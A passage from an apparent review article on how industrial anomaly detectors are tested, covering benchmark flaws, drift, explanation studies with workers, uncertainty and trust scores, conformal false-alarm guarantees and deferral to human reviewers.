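- **Some labels are wrong.** A Curiosity channel freezes at a constant value three times, but only one of the three is labelled as an anomaly. A detector that found all three would get two false alarms.
- **Many anomalies come at the end.** A program that always flagged the last reading would have a good chance of being right.

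NASA's own paper supports the first point. Hundman and colleagues, who released the NASA data, classed 59% of the anomalies in it as the kind that properly set limits would probably catch.

Wu and Keogh tuned their single lines of code by searching for the settings that best fitted each recording's known answers, which an engineer with a new recording could not do. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem, but they do show that a high score on this data doesn't require a sophisticated model. Wu and Keogh conclude that researchers should abandon all four collections and discount papers that rely mainly on them.

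*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* partly disagrees with the criticism of anomalies that fall at the end of a recording. Some machines do run until they fail, so the pattern may be natural in their data. That is fair for a pump or a bearing, but a test still needs long healthy recordings to show that the detector isn't just flagging the end of every recording.

ESA's team designed its benchmark to avoid the four faults. They left out a third satellite partly because its anomalies were too easy to detect. In the data they kept, anomalies and rare events make up less than 2% of the readings and are scattered across years of normal operation. The team checked the labels several times with the help of detection software, but accepts that some errors are inevitable.

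Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each test recording has exactly one anomaly and the detector only has to pick its most likely location. This makes scores easy to understand, but a detector could locate every anomaly correctly and still raise constant false alarms on a healthy machine. Wu and Keogh say researchers should test for false alarms separately.

### Simple methods and general-purpose models

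A newer collection, TSB-AD, corrects inconsistent labels and has a more realistic spread of anomalies. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, uses TSB-AD and drops point adjustment. Liu and Paparrizos, who published TSB-AD in 2024, tested 40 methods on it and found that simple statistical methods and small networks often did better than more elaborate ones. The 40 included general-purpose time-series models, which developers train on many kinds of recordings so that they can work on new ones with little or no further training. These models were promising at finding single odd readings but were not the best overall.

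The spacecraft results are similar but less consistent. Simple detectors did best on ESA's second satellite, but NASA's neural networks did best on the first. In Allegrini and Pompei's competition entry, logistic regression, a basic statistical method, was generally better than an LSTM at combining the channels. But the entry also shows that a complicated system can do well when it has labelled anomalies to learn from.

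No method is clearly best overall, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* attributes this largely to flawed evaluation. An operator therefore can't infer much about how well a detector will work from a vendor's claim that it uses the latest kind of model. A comparison with a simple limit on the same data would be more informative.

### A filter that failed as soon as conditions changed

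The same problems affect factory inspection. After a machine solders parts to a circuit board, a camera system checks the joints. It flags so many good joints as faulty that factories employ people to recheck them. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) studies learned filters meant to remove these false alarms before a person sees them.

Pfab and Rothering reviewed four earlier studies of such filters and found that none had published its data or code, or repeated its experiment with different random starting points. Two relied mainly on accuracy, which is a poor measure when real defects are rare. About 99.2% of the alarms in their own data were false, and only one of the five models in their first experiment was more accurate than a filter that dismissed every alarm.

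Pfab and Rothering therefore set targets in advance. A filter had to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and let through no more than 1% of the real defects. They split the first half of their data at random into training and test sets, in the usual way. Two models met the targets on average, though not in every run.

They then tested both models on the second half of the data, which was collected later. One model let through 5% to 9% of the defects and the other 10% to 15%. Both missed the target from the first batch onwards. The measurements had changed over time, and the random split had hidden this by putting samples from every part of the first half into both the training and the test data.

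Whether a factory should reject such a filter depends on how much a missed defect costs compared with a manual check. In the first later batch, the second model removed 67% of the false alarms and let through 10% of the defects. If the mix of alarms had stayed the same, 10,000 alarms would include about 80 real defects. The filter would save about 6,600 manual checks and let through eight defects, so it would save money if a missed defect cost less than about 800 checks. That could be true for a cheap toy but probably not for a car's brakes. In either case, the factory would miss defects at about ten times the rate it had planned for.

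The factory might also take a long time to notice, because it learns which alarms are real from the people who check them, and the filter removes many of those checks. Pfab and Rothering suggest continuing to check a random sample of the dismissed alarms.

### What a test has to show

An operator wants to know how well a detector will work on the operator's own machines next year, so the test should include machines that the developer did not use for training. A good result on one machine may be almost useless for predicting the result on another. On ESA's data, the isolation forest scored 0.949 on the second satellite but less than 0.001 on the first, even though the team trained it separately for each satellite.

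The test data should also come from a later period than the training data, as in ESA's benchmark, which tests on the second half of each mission. The developer should fix the threshold before seeing the test data. Testing on later data from the same satellites doesn't show how a detector would do on a new one, so an operator needs evidence from both later data and new satellites.

Finally, the developer should report how many separate false alarms the detector raises per month across all the machines and channels it will monitor. Precision alone isn't enough because it depends on how common faults are. Counting false alarms requires a test with long healthy periods, and the CARE score for wind turbines also takes such periods into account.

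Suppose a detector raises two false alarms a month and catches 80% of faults. In a one-month test with ten faults, it has eight correct alarms and two false ones, a precision of 80%. At a plant with only one fault a year, the same detector raises 24 false alarms and catches 0.8 faults a year on average, so its precision is about 3%. By the cost rule from the first section, its alarms are worth acting on only if a missed fault costs more than 30 times as much as a false alarm. An operator could work this out from the monthly false alarm rate but not from the test's precision.

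Operators with a few years of records could run such a test themselves by giving the developer older data from some of their machines and holding back the newer data and all data from the other machines. They should also count the false alarms and missed faults from their existing fixed limits over the same period, since the new detector has to beat those numbers.

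## Do explanations help? Tests with factory workers and plant engineers

Even with a well-tested detector, the operator must decide what to do about each alarm. Many developers therefore add an explanation of the alarm, such as a list of the sensors that contributed most to it. They expect the explanation to increase operators' trust in the detector, improve their decisions, and show accurately how the model reached its result.

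An explanation can do one of these things without the others. A convincing chart might increase a technician's trust but worsen their decision by persuading them to accept a false alarm. A chart might also show truthfully that the model relies on an irrelevant sensor, which should make the technician trust it less.

### How rarely researchers ask the users

*Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Mohd Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021) reviewed 35 papers on explainable methods for detecting, diagnosing and predicting faults. People played very little part in these studies, and almost none of the papers measured how good the explanations were.

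Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) reviewed 102 papers in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance: A Survey of Current Methods, Challenges and Opportunities*. They excluded another 34 for mentioning an explanation method without showing an explanation. They note that the people affected by predictive maintenance have received much less attention than the models.

SHAP was by far the most common method in the 102 papers. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems for factory workers, argues that such methods make sense to data scientists, but that operators can rarely tell from them what to do. In its example of a system that monitors workers' fatigue, SHAP identified maximum heart rate and the angular velocity of a chest sensor as the main predictors, but a supervisor would still have to work out whether anyone needed a break.

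### A heat map for circuit boards

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiment on explanations, which took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. Workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of printed circuit boards, or about ten seconds per image. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing component.

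Every worker saw a score between 0 and 100 from an AI model. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map that highlighted the parts of the image that differed from a faultless board.

Fifty-six workers took part, but the researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged almost 14 years of experience. The table gives the average result per worker, with the numbers of boards calculated from the published percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved.

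| | Balanced accuracy | Defective boards found, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 95.6% | 26 | 3 |
| Workers with the score | 88.6% | 23 | 8 |
| Workers with the score and heat map | 96.3% | 26 | Fewer than 1 |

The heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heat map did not slow the workers down.

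Workers who had only the score would have done better if they had always followed it. The model was right about 195 of the 200 images, but these workers overruled it on about 13 of those 195, compared with about three for workers with the heat map.

The heat map also helped workers reject bad advice. They overruled 96.9% of the model's errors, compared with 86.4% for workers without the map. But the model made only five errors, so the difference is about half an image per worker. Most of the benefit came from workers overruling the model less often when it was right.

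Senoner and colleagues expected explanations to help because experts can compare them with what they know. But when they repeated the test online with non-experts, the heat map still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. This suggests that much of its value comes from showing people where to look, since someone who looks at the right spot can often see that a component is missing.

Explanations based on sensor data are harder to check by eye. If a chart attributes most of an alarm to bearing temperature, the technician knows which part to suspect but cannot see a crack in a temperature reading, and checking may require stopping the machine. The Siemens experiment was about visual inspection, and the researchers recommend further tests of methods such as SHAP on tables of measurements.

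The model at Siemens was also unusually reliable, with 26 of its 29 alarms correct. This was partly because 14% of the boards had defects, more than the workers would normally see. Accepting its alarms was a good habit to learn, but it could be expensive with a detector whose alarms are mostly false.

### Tests closer to the control room

Some recent experiments resemble industrial monitoring more closely, but they do not settle whether explanations help. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. It compared four levels of support, the highest of which included an AI system that helped with decisions. This design can show whether the AI system is useful, but it cannot separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice.

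Security analysts also decide which of many automated alarms to act on. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) found that the style of explanation affected the accuracy of their decisions, their workload and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. The study used simulated tasks and a fairly small group.

The most useful evidence from people who work in plants comes from Idaho National Laboratory's prototype for PSEG's nuclear plants. It checks for fouling in the waterboxes, cooling-system chambers that can clog with debris. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues showed two users six scenarios in which the model classified a pump as healthy or fouled, with low, medium or high confidence. The screen also ranked the readings by their importance to the model.

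The model reported fouling in three of the scenarios, so the two users had six chances in total to act on it. They recommended maintenance only once, when the model's confidence was above 90%.

The explanations were part of the reason. The model used three motor temperatures that the users considered useless for diagnosing fouling, and the users became more sceptical when the explanations ranked these highly. The users may well have been right, since one of the three was the bearing temperature that rises every summer. If so, the explanations helped by reducing trust in the model.

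The users also said they would trust the model more if it made decisions the way they did. But a model that only reproduces an analyst's reasoning adds little. It would be most valuable when it detected something the analyst had missed, which is probably also when its reasoning would look strangest.

A later version, VIPER, added forecasts and charts comparing each reading with its past values. In the 2023 conference survey by Walker and colleagues, 28 of the 32 respondents agreed that the explanation panel made them more comfortable with the model's recommendation. Yet only seven said they would trust the model if it contradicted their own conclusion, and only 11 said they would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm.

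Walker, Lin and colleagues then tested VIPER with seven people who had some experience of nuclear maintenance (*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, 2024). Six correctly identified the model's diagnosis. Most said they used the table of important readings to verify it.

That table is a weak check because it comes from the same model. If the model has learned a false pattern, the table will correctly show that the model used it. Users can catch the error only by comparing the table with what they know about the pump, as the two users in 2022 did.

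The researchers also showed VIPER to PSEG's employees at a company exhibition. Several asked for normal ranges, vibration readings or an estimate of the time to failure, and 17 of the 22 who answered found nothing on the screen unnecessary. The employees seem to want evidence about the machine that they can check themselves at least as much as they want an explanation of the algorithm.

None of the Idaho studies shows that explanations improve decisions, because none compared people who had an explanation with people who did not. The team has proposed such an experiment. One group would see only the diagnosis, another would also see the readings, and a third would see both plus the explanation. But the experiment would measure trust, so it would not show whether the third group made better decisions.

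### When explanations make bad advice convincing

Scores on a trust questionnaire are fairly easy to raise. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of software that suggests which settings to try next. Rules, pictures and text all increased trust. With rules, for instance, the average score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) returns to heat maps, including those for the Siemens circuit boards, and adds text written by a language model. It mainly measures how well people feel they understand the system and how much they trust it, neither of which shows whether they would find more defects.

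In a second experiment, Senoner and colleagues asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with an AI score and with or without a heat map. The heat map raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, and the share of the model's correct judgements they accepted from 72.4% to 82.1%.

But workers with the heat map also accepted more of the model's mistakes, overruling 50.8% of them, compared with 57.7% for those without it. The model made only five errors, so the difference is about a third of an image per person and could be due to chance. At Siemens, participants with the heat map overruled more of the model's errors than those without it.

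The radiologists still did better overall because the model was right about 45 of the 50 images. A fault detector's alarms may be much less reliable. Suppose that an explanation makes a crew accept 9.7% more of all true alarms and 6.9% more of all false ones, the same changes as among the radiologists. With 21 false alarms for each true one, as in the first section's example, the explanation saves money only if

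0.097 × C_miss > 21 × 0.069 × C_false

The cost ratio therefore has to be above about 15. If the explanation increased acceptance of true and false alarms equally, the ratio would have to be above 21, and the plant could get the same result by telling the crew to answer more alarms. An explanation is more useful than that instruction only if it helps people tell true alarms from false ones.

Researchers have run many more tests of this kind in health care than in maintenance. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that features that explain AI results or show their uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

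A better experiment would record what people think before they see the model's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with people judging possible cyberattacks on drones. It measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their view when the advice is wrong. If an explanation raises the first rate but lowers the second, people are probably just following the advice more, whether or not it is right.

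Asking users for their own judgement first might also reduce over-reliance in everyday use. At the PSEG exhibition, one participant suggested that VIPER should show its diagnosis only after users had entered their own. This would make users think about the readings and give the plant a record of how often they and the model agreed. But most of the agreement would come from easy cases, such as healthy pumps, and could lead users to trust the model on difficult cases without evidence that it handles them well.

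### Two truthful explanations that disagree

An explanation can mislead people even if the method behind it works correctly. Besides SHAP, VIPER offers LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the readings and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which readings would affect the score if they changed slightly.

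Suppose a detector's score is the larger of the excess temperature and the excess vibration, measured on the same scale. SHAP compares the readings with normal ones, where both excesses are zero. LIME uses only very small changes to the readings.

| Temperature excess | Vibration excess | Score | SHAP's shares | LIME's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Temperature 2.6, vibration 2.5 | All temperature |
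| 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | Temperature 2.5, vibration 2.6 | All vibration |

The readings barely change between the two rows and the score stays the same, but LIME's explanation reverses. SHAP divides responsibility for the score almost equally in both rows. Both methods describe the model correctly, but a technician who sees only LIME's explanation might inspect the wrong part.

Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, found a similar disagreement on 1,000 simulated machine records. LIME's ranking of the readings for one record differed noticeably from a random forest's own ranking. Some difference is expected, because the forest's ranking describes the whole dataset and LIME's describes a single record, but technicians need someone to explain this to them.

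Sensors that rise and fall together cause another problem. Imagine two thermometers on the same bearing, both reading three degrees above normal. Three models could give the same score and very different explanations:

| Model's formula | Score | SHAP's share for thermometer A | SHAP's share for thermometer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A + B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 × A − B | 6 | 9 | −3 |

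As long as the thermometers give the same readings, accuracy tests can't distinguish these models. Chance during training may determine which one the developer gets. SHAP describes each formula accurately, but the differences between the explanations provide no information about the bearing.

Splitting a score among related sensors can also hide the most important cause. If six thermometers on a bearing get one point each and an oil-pressure sensor gets two, the oil-pressure sensor would top the chart, even though the bearing accounts for six of the eight points. Adding up the points for each component before showing them would fix this.

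Developers can test an explanation by setting the reading it ranks as most important back to normal and running the model again. If the score hardly falls, the explanation was probably wrong or another sensor carries the same information. This test can also mislead when sensors are related, because resetting one of two thermometers on a hot bearing creates a combination of readings that was not in the model's training data.

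Cummins and colleagues describe researchers who checked SHAP's explanations of gas-compressor faults against the reports written about each fault. Plants that keep good repair records could do the same.

Putting an explanation into words can introduce new errors. The Idaho team used a vision-language model to describe VIPER's charts. When describing a LIME chart, the model expanded "DT" (differential temperature) as "Digital Thermometer". It also named two different temperatures as the strongest evidence of a fault. Walker and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the model had interpreted all the charts correctly. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a fluent description makes the remaining ones harder to notice.

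### Models that people can read

One way to avoid these problems is to use a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, which could misdescribe it. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in a 2019 paper about high-stakes decisions. For example, a short decision tree might flag possible fouling if the cooling water warms up too much while the motor current is abnormal. An engineer can read that rule, object to it and test it.

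It is unclear whether simple models are less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Maged and colleagues report that fault detection researchers more often explain a complex model after training it than build a readable one, and take this as a sign that researchers prefer performance to readability. Mohd Nor and colleagues found no sign that explainable methods reduced accuracy. But none of the 35 papers they reviewed reported a bad result, so their finding may reflect which results get published more than how accurate the methods are. Neither simple nor complex models did consistently better in the spacecraft tests, so an operator would have to compare both on the plant's own records.

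A comparison between a readable model and a more accurate one should include the people who use them. At Siemens, workers who saw only a score did 7 points worse than the model. A readable model that was 3 points less accurate could have led to better decisions if the workers had followed it when it was right. A good heat map solved the problem without making the model less accurate, but an equally clear explanation may not exist for vibration or pressure data.

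Simple models also become hard to read as they grow. A decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings. Even a readable formula can be strange. The third model in the thermometer example is "3 × A − B", but an engineer would reasonably ask why a higher reading from thermometer B makes the bearing seem healthier.

### Explaining the change in the data

*Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for explaining what changed in the readings without having to describe a hidden model. The method starts with an ordinary algorithm that proposes moments when a machine's behaviour may have changed. Such algorithms often react to random fluctuations.

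Their method, CHASM, then compares each sensor's typical value, spread and distribution shape before and after each proposed change, along with how the sensors vary together. If the differences are no larger than chance would produce, it rejects the change. Otherwise it reports which sensors and which properties changed. It needs no labelled faults, and a few extreme readings should not distort the results.

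An engineer might learn that one pressure became more variable on Tuesday, or that two temperatures stopped moving together. Anyone can check such a statement on a chart, much as the Siemens workers could look at the highlighted part of a board.

Witulska and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, vibration data from a motorbike, and records from a compressor at an oil and gas company. In one experiment, detection with the added check scored 23 times better than detection alone on a measure of percentage error. These tests used only data, so they don't show whether the method would help operators make better decisions.

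The plant still has to choose a threshold for this check, and even a real change is often harmless. The compressor's readings changed much more often because it was running differently than because of growing damage. An engineer who learns that the pressure became more variable on Tuesday still has to find out whether somebody changed the load.

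## Gas turbines and warehouse machinery: attaching calibrated uncertainty to alarms

An engineer who knows which readings changed still has to judge how likely the alarm is to be right. Some developers try to help by attaching an uncertainty estimate to each output. One of the most detailed recent models of this kind predicts a turbine's emissions rather than its faults, but its developers could check it on only one machine, a problem that fault detectors share.

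### A trust score for 57 gas turbines

Measuring the nitrogen oxides in a gas turbine's exhaust is expensive, so operators sometimes estimate them from other readings, such as temperatures and speeds. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) uses operating data from 57 turbines but emissions measurements from just one. It gives each prediction a trust score from 0 to 100, so that operators of the other 56 turbines know which predictions to doubt.

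The score combines four signals. Two of them, the predicted noise and the disagreement between several neural networks, work as in the detector by Mohammadi and colleagues from the first section. The third is the distance between the current readings and the training data. The fourth is a confidence value between 0 and 1, which the networks learn from their own errors. Its training target is exp(−error / 5), so a perfect prediction should get 1 and a prediction off by 5 emissions units should get about 0.37.

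Another model, trained on the turbine with measurements, estimates the usual size of the error for each combination of signals. The software converts this expected error into the trust score and a label of high, medium or low trust. It also lists reasons for a reduced score, such as disagreement between the networks.

| Trust level | Predictions on the measured turbine | Average error (normalised) | Predictions on the other turbines |
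|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,401 | 0.22 | 111,652 |
| Medium | 68 | 0.77 | 128,825 |
| Low | 4 | 1.11 | 9,346 |

The error rises as trust falls, but the figure for low trust comes from only four predictions. On the measured turbine, 99% of predictions were rated high trust, compared with 45% on the others. So for more than half of the predictions on the other turbines, the evidence about the likely error comes from 72 cases. The study doesn't make clear whether the predictions in the table were separate from those used to train the error model. If they weren't, the training itself produced some of the pattern.

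High trust may also mean different things on different turbines. Among high-trust predictions, the networks disagreed about ten times more on the other turbines than on the measured one, so the average error there is probably higher than 0.22.

The evidence for the confidence value alone is better. On the measured turbine, the average error was 0.202 over all predictions, 0.117 over the most confident half and 0.070 over the most confident tenth. An operator who accepted only that tenth would get accurate predictions but would have none for the other 90% of cases.

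Potts and colleagues describe the trust score as an estimate of reliability and recommend testing it on more turbines with measurements. A fault detector would be harder to test this way because a plant usually learns whether an alarm was right only when somebody opens the machine, whereas every emissions prediction can be checked against a sensor.

### Holding back alarms in unfamiliar conditions

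Mohammadi and colleagues built their detector to widen its threshold when the process is noisy and to report no result when its networks' outputs differ too much. They tested it on a simulated pair of water tanks, the system that injects urea to clean a diesel truck's exhaust, and the air intake of a petrol engine.

The table compares it with a fixed threshold. False alarms are the share of healthy readings that led to an alarm, and misses are the share of readings during a fault that did not. A fault can therefore set off an alarm even if many of its readings are missed.

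| System | Error | Fixed threshold | Threshold that widens with noise | Widening threshold, with alarms held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | False alarms | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| | Misses | 14.2% | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | False alarms | 15.0% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| | Misses | 36.5% | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| Engine | False alarms | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | Misses | 34.6% | 35.9% | 38.4% |

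Almost all of the reduction in false alarms came from widening the threshold. Holding back alarms in unfamiliar conditions barely changed the false-alarm rate but raised the miss rate by 1.7 to 3 percentage points. Faults also push readings outside the range of the training data, so the detector can misclassify a fault as an unfamiliar but healthy condition.

This test probably understates the value of holding alarms back, because the healthy test data closely resembled the training data and a detector in service would encounter more new conditions. Holding alarms back also helped the detector avoid attributing faults to the wrong part. Each residual covers one part of the system and should not respond to faults elsewhere. In the water tanks, residuals wrongly responded to such faults 9.1% of the time without holding alarms back and 2.2% of the time with it.

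Whether fewer false alarms justify more misses depends on how common faults are. In the truck exhaust, the complete method cut false alarms by 11.4 percentage points but raised misses by 14.3 points. If the system is faulty 1% of the time, the method saves money unless a missed reading costs more than about 78 times as much as a false alarm. If it is faulty 10% of the time, that limit falls to about seven times.

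In the results above, "out of range" counts as no alarm. A plant could catch some of the missed faults by having someone follow up every "out of range" message.

### Amazon's warehouse machines

Amazon monitors the conveyor belts and other machines in its warehouses with sensors for vibration, temperature and motor current. *M2AD* (Alnegheimish, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a new detector on ten months of data from 130 machines at two sites. Amazon's existing system used fixed vibration limits, taken partly from international standards. Only 19.2% of its alarms were correct at one site and 23.1% at the other.

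| | Site A, existing limits | Site A, M2AD | Site B, existing limits | Site B, M2AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 19.2% | 35.3% | 23.1% | 26.9% |
| Recall | 2.7% | 17.4% | 22.5% | 44.8% |

M2AD improved both figures at both sites. False alarms per true alarm fell from 4.2 to 1.8 at site A and from 3.3 to 2.7 at site B. By the cost rule from the first section, M2AD's alarms are worth acting on at site B if a missed fault costs more than 2.7 times as much as a false alarm. But M2AD still missed more than half the faults at site B and more than four fifths at site A.

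M2AD starts with a neural network that predicts every sensor's reading. The gap between the predicted and actual reading is called the residual. For each sensor, M2AD then estimates a p-value, which is how often a healthy machine would produce a residual at least as extreme as the current one. A motor's current behaves differently when the motor is running and when it is off, so M2AD describes its healthy residuals with two bell curves.

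The next step combines the sensors' p-values into one score for the machine. The textbook formula assumes that the sensors are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose two thermometers on the same bearing always give the same reading, and both have a p-value of 5%. The combined p-value should still be 5%, because the second thermometer adds no information, but the formula gives about 1.7%. A detector that used this formula would raise far too many alarms.

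M2AD instead fits a curve to the machine's combined scores from training and sets the threshold from that curve. On public data from 28 computer servers, this raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.91. Using several bell curves per sensor instead of one made almost no difference.

The threshold that Alnegheimish and colleagues call calibrated controls how often healthy machines set off alarms, but it does not give the probability that a particular alarm is real. The technician gets a list of the five sensors that contributed most to the alarm. In the server data, which record the cause of each anomaly, the top sensor was a correct one 81% of the time.

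The Amazon comparison also can't show how much the new threshold helped, because M2AD used temperature and motor current as well as vibration. On machines with workload data, adding the number of packages processed and the machine's availability also cut false alarms, by 16.5% at site A and 12% at site B.

Amazon had no record of which machines were faulty, so the study counted an alarm as correct if a technician filed a work order for unplanned maintenance one to seven days later. Some alarms could have met this standard by chance, especially at site A, which had six times as many breakdown orders as site B. The study does not report how often random alarms would have met it.

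M2AD flagged about one anomaly per machine every two months. Alnegheimish and colleagues consider such a low rate crucial for gaining technicians' trust, but they did not measure whether it increased that trust.

### A guaranteed false-alarm rate

M2AD's threshold is only as good as the curves that its developers fit to the data. Conformal p-values avoid this problem by comparing a new score directly with scores from healthy operation. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how to calculate them for any detector. The developer sets aside n healthy readings that the model did not train on, and runs the detector on them. The p-value of a new reading is then

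p = (1 + number of healthy scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 healthy scores are at least as extreme as the new one, the p-value is 3/100, or 3%.

If the new reading is also healthy and conditions have not changed, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five most extreme. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 5% will therefore do so on at most 5% of healthy readings. The same holds for any threshold a, whatever the distribution of the data: at most a fraction a of healthy readings will raise an alarm.

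Like the "probability of anomaly" in the helicopter trials, a p-value measures only how unusual a reading is, not how likely a fault is.

The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so strict levels need a lot of healthy data. For a machine tested once a minute:

| Level | Healthy readings needed | False alarms if all readings are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 14.4 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1.4 a day |
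| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | One a week |
| 1 in 525,600 | 525,599 | One a year |

To promise no more than one false alarm a year on average, the developer needs about a year of healthy readings, or about ten years to promise no more than one a decade. Testing less often doesn't help, because the healthy readings also arrive more slowly. The developer can pool healthy data from a fleet of identical machines, but the fleet also produces more false alarms, so the two effects cancel out if the limit applies to the whole fleet.

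Operators may care more about precision, the share of alarms that are real, than about the false-alarm rate on healthy readings. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the average share of false alarms among the machines it flags. If a plant checks 1,000 machines and wants this share to be at most half, the procedure flags a single machine only if its p-value is at most 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 healthy readings. It can flag ten machines together if each has a p-value of at most 0.5%, which requires only 199, so the plant needs more healthy data when faults are rarer.

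### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of healthy data a developer might have collected, so any one developer's false alarm rate can be higher than the chosen level. With 999 independent healthy readings and a level of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that the real rate is more than three times that level, which would mean over four false alarms a day. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of developers, such as 95%, but it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

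Drift is a bigger problem, because the guarantee assumes that new healthy readings resemble the old ones. The tests on water-treatment systems and wind turbines showed that they often don't.

Readings taken close together are also similar, so 9,999 readings from one week cover only that week's weather. The guarantee assumes that the order of the readings doesn't matter, but it does in a machine that warms up and cools down. If a hot day makes one healthy reading look unusual, the next hundred may look unusual too, producing false alarms in clusters.

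Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, adapt the method by giving each past reading a weight between 0 and 1. Readings from conditions like the present ones should count more. If W is the sum of the weights, the false-alarm rate is at most

a + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (W + 1)

Each w is a weight, and each d measures how much the statistical pattern would change if that past reading swapped places with the new one. If swapping makes no difference, every d is zero and the original guarantee holds. Otherwise the rate can exceed a by an amount that an operator usually can't calculate, because nobody knows the values of d.

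Giving old readings less weight also raises the smallest possible p-value, which becomes 1 / (W + 1), where W is the total weight of the readings. If 9,999 readings have an average weight of one half, the strictest possible level is about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they all have full weight.

Martinez Gil and colleagues at IBM tested their method on seven public datasets. With one of the forecasting models they tried, the gap between the target and actual false-alarm rates averaged 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the unweighted method and 7.5 for a bell curve. A plant that wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs a much smaller gap, though the method did stay closer to the target than the alternatives at low rates.

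An adaptive detector can also adjust to a fault. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that theirs detects the start of an anomaly and then quickly adapts to it, which reduces the number of alarms. This is convenient if the machine has only changed speed. But if a bearing is failing slowly, the detector may start to classify the damage as normal, so the plant has to keep the alarm open until somebody checks the machine.

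Even when all the assumptions hold, conformal p-values do not limit how many faults a detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would still meet the guaranteed false-alarm rate. At a level of 1%, it would raise an alarm on 1% of healthy readings and 1% of faulty ones. A vendor who advertises a guaranteed false-alarm rate should therefore also show how many faults the detector caught at that rate.

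### Handing uncertain cases to a person

When a detector is unsure, it can refer the case to a person. This adds the cost of the person's time to the costs of false alarms and missed faults. Suppose that an inspection costs $1,000, a missed fault costs $50,000, and an engineer can settle a doubtful case for $100 by studying the data. If the probability of a fault is q, the expected costs are:

- $50,000 × q for doing nothing
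- $1,000 × (1 − q) for sending a crew
- $100 for asking the engineer

Asking the engineer is cheapest when q is between 0.2% and 90%. If a review cost $600, that range would shrink to 1.2% to 40%. If a review cost more than about $980, it would never be worthwhile.

This assumes that the engineer is always right. If the engineer misses one fault in five, a case with a 10% chance of a fault costs $100 for the review plus an average of $1,000 for missed faults. Sending a crew straight away costs only $900. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same general point that referring a case is useful only if the expert handles it better than the model. The engineer may be no better than the model at diagnosing a fault from an ambiguous vibration chart.

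Perini and Davis (2023), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection*, tested a method that needs no labelled faults to choose which cases to refer to a person. It estimates whether slightly different training data would have changed the detector's output, and refers the cases where the output could easily have changed. Most of these have scores close to the threshold.

Across 34 public datasets and 12 detectors, the method referred 12.9% of cases and reduced the average cost by about 19% compared with never referring. A version that used the correct answers to choose its cutoff did only slightly better. But the data came from fields such as medicine and finance, and no people took part, as Perini and Davis assigned a fixed cost to each referral. In the main test, that cost equalled the share of anomalies in the data, so with 5% anomalies, a referral cost a twentieth as much as an error.

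A referral rate of 12.9% would also be far too high for many plants. A detector that checked one machine every minute would refer about 186 readings a day, so the software would have to group them into a few cases. If designers set the penalty for referrals too low, the system may refer every reading. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model that learned when to defer to a human deferred every case when the penalty for doing so was very low.

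Perini and Davis advise against referring cases to a person just because they are unfamiliar. Real anomalies are often unfamiliar too, so the detector would refer most of them and seldom identify one itself. The same problem caused extra misses for Mohammadi and colleagues, although with referral a person at least sees the case.

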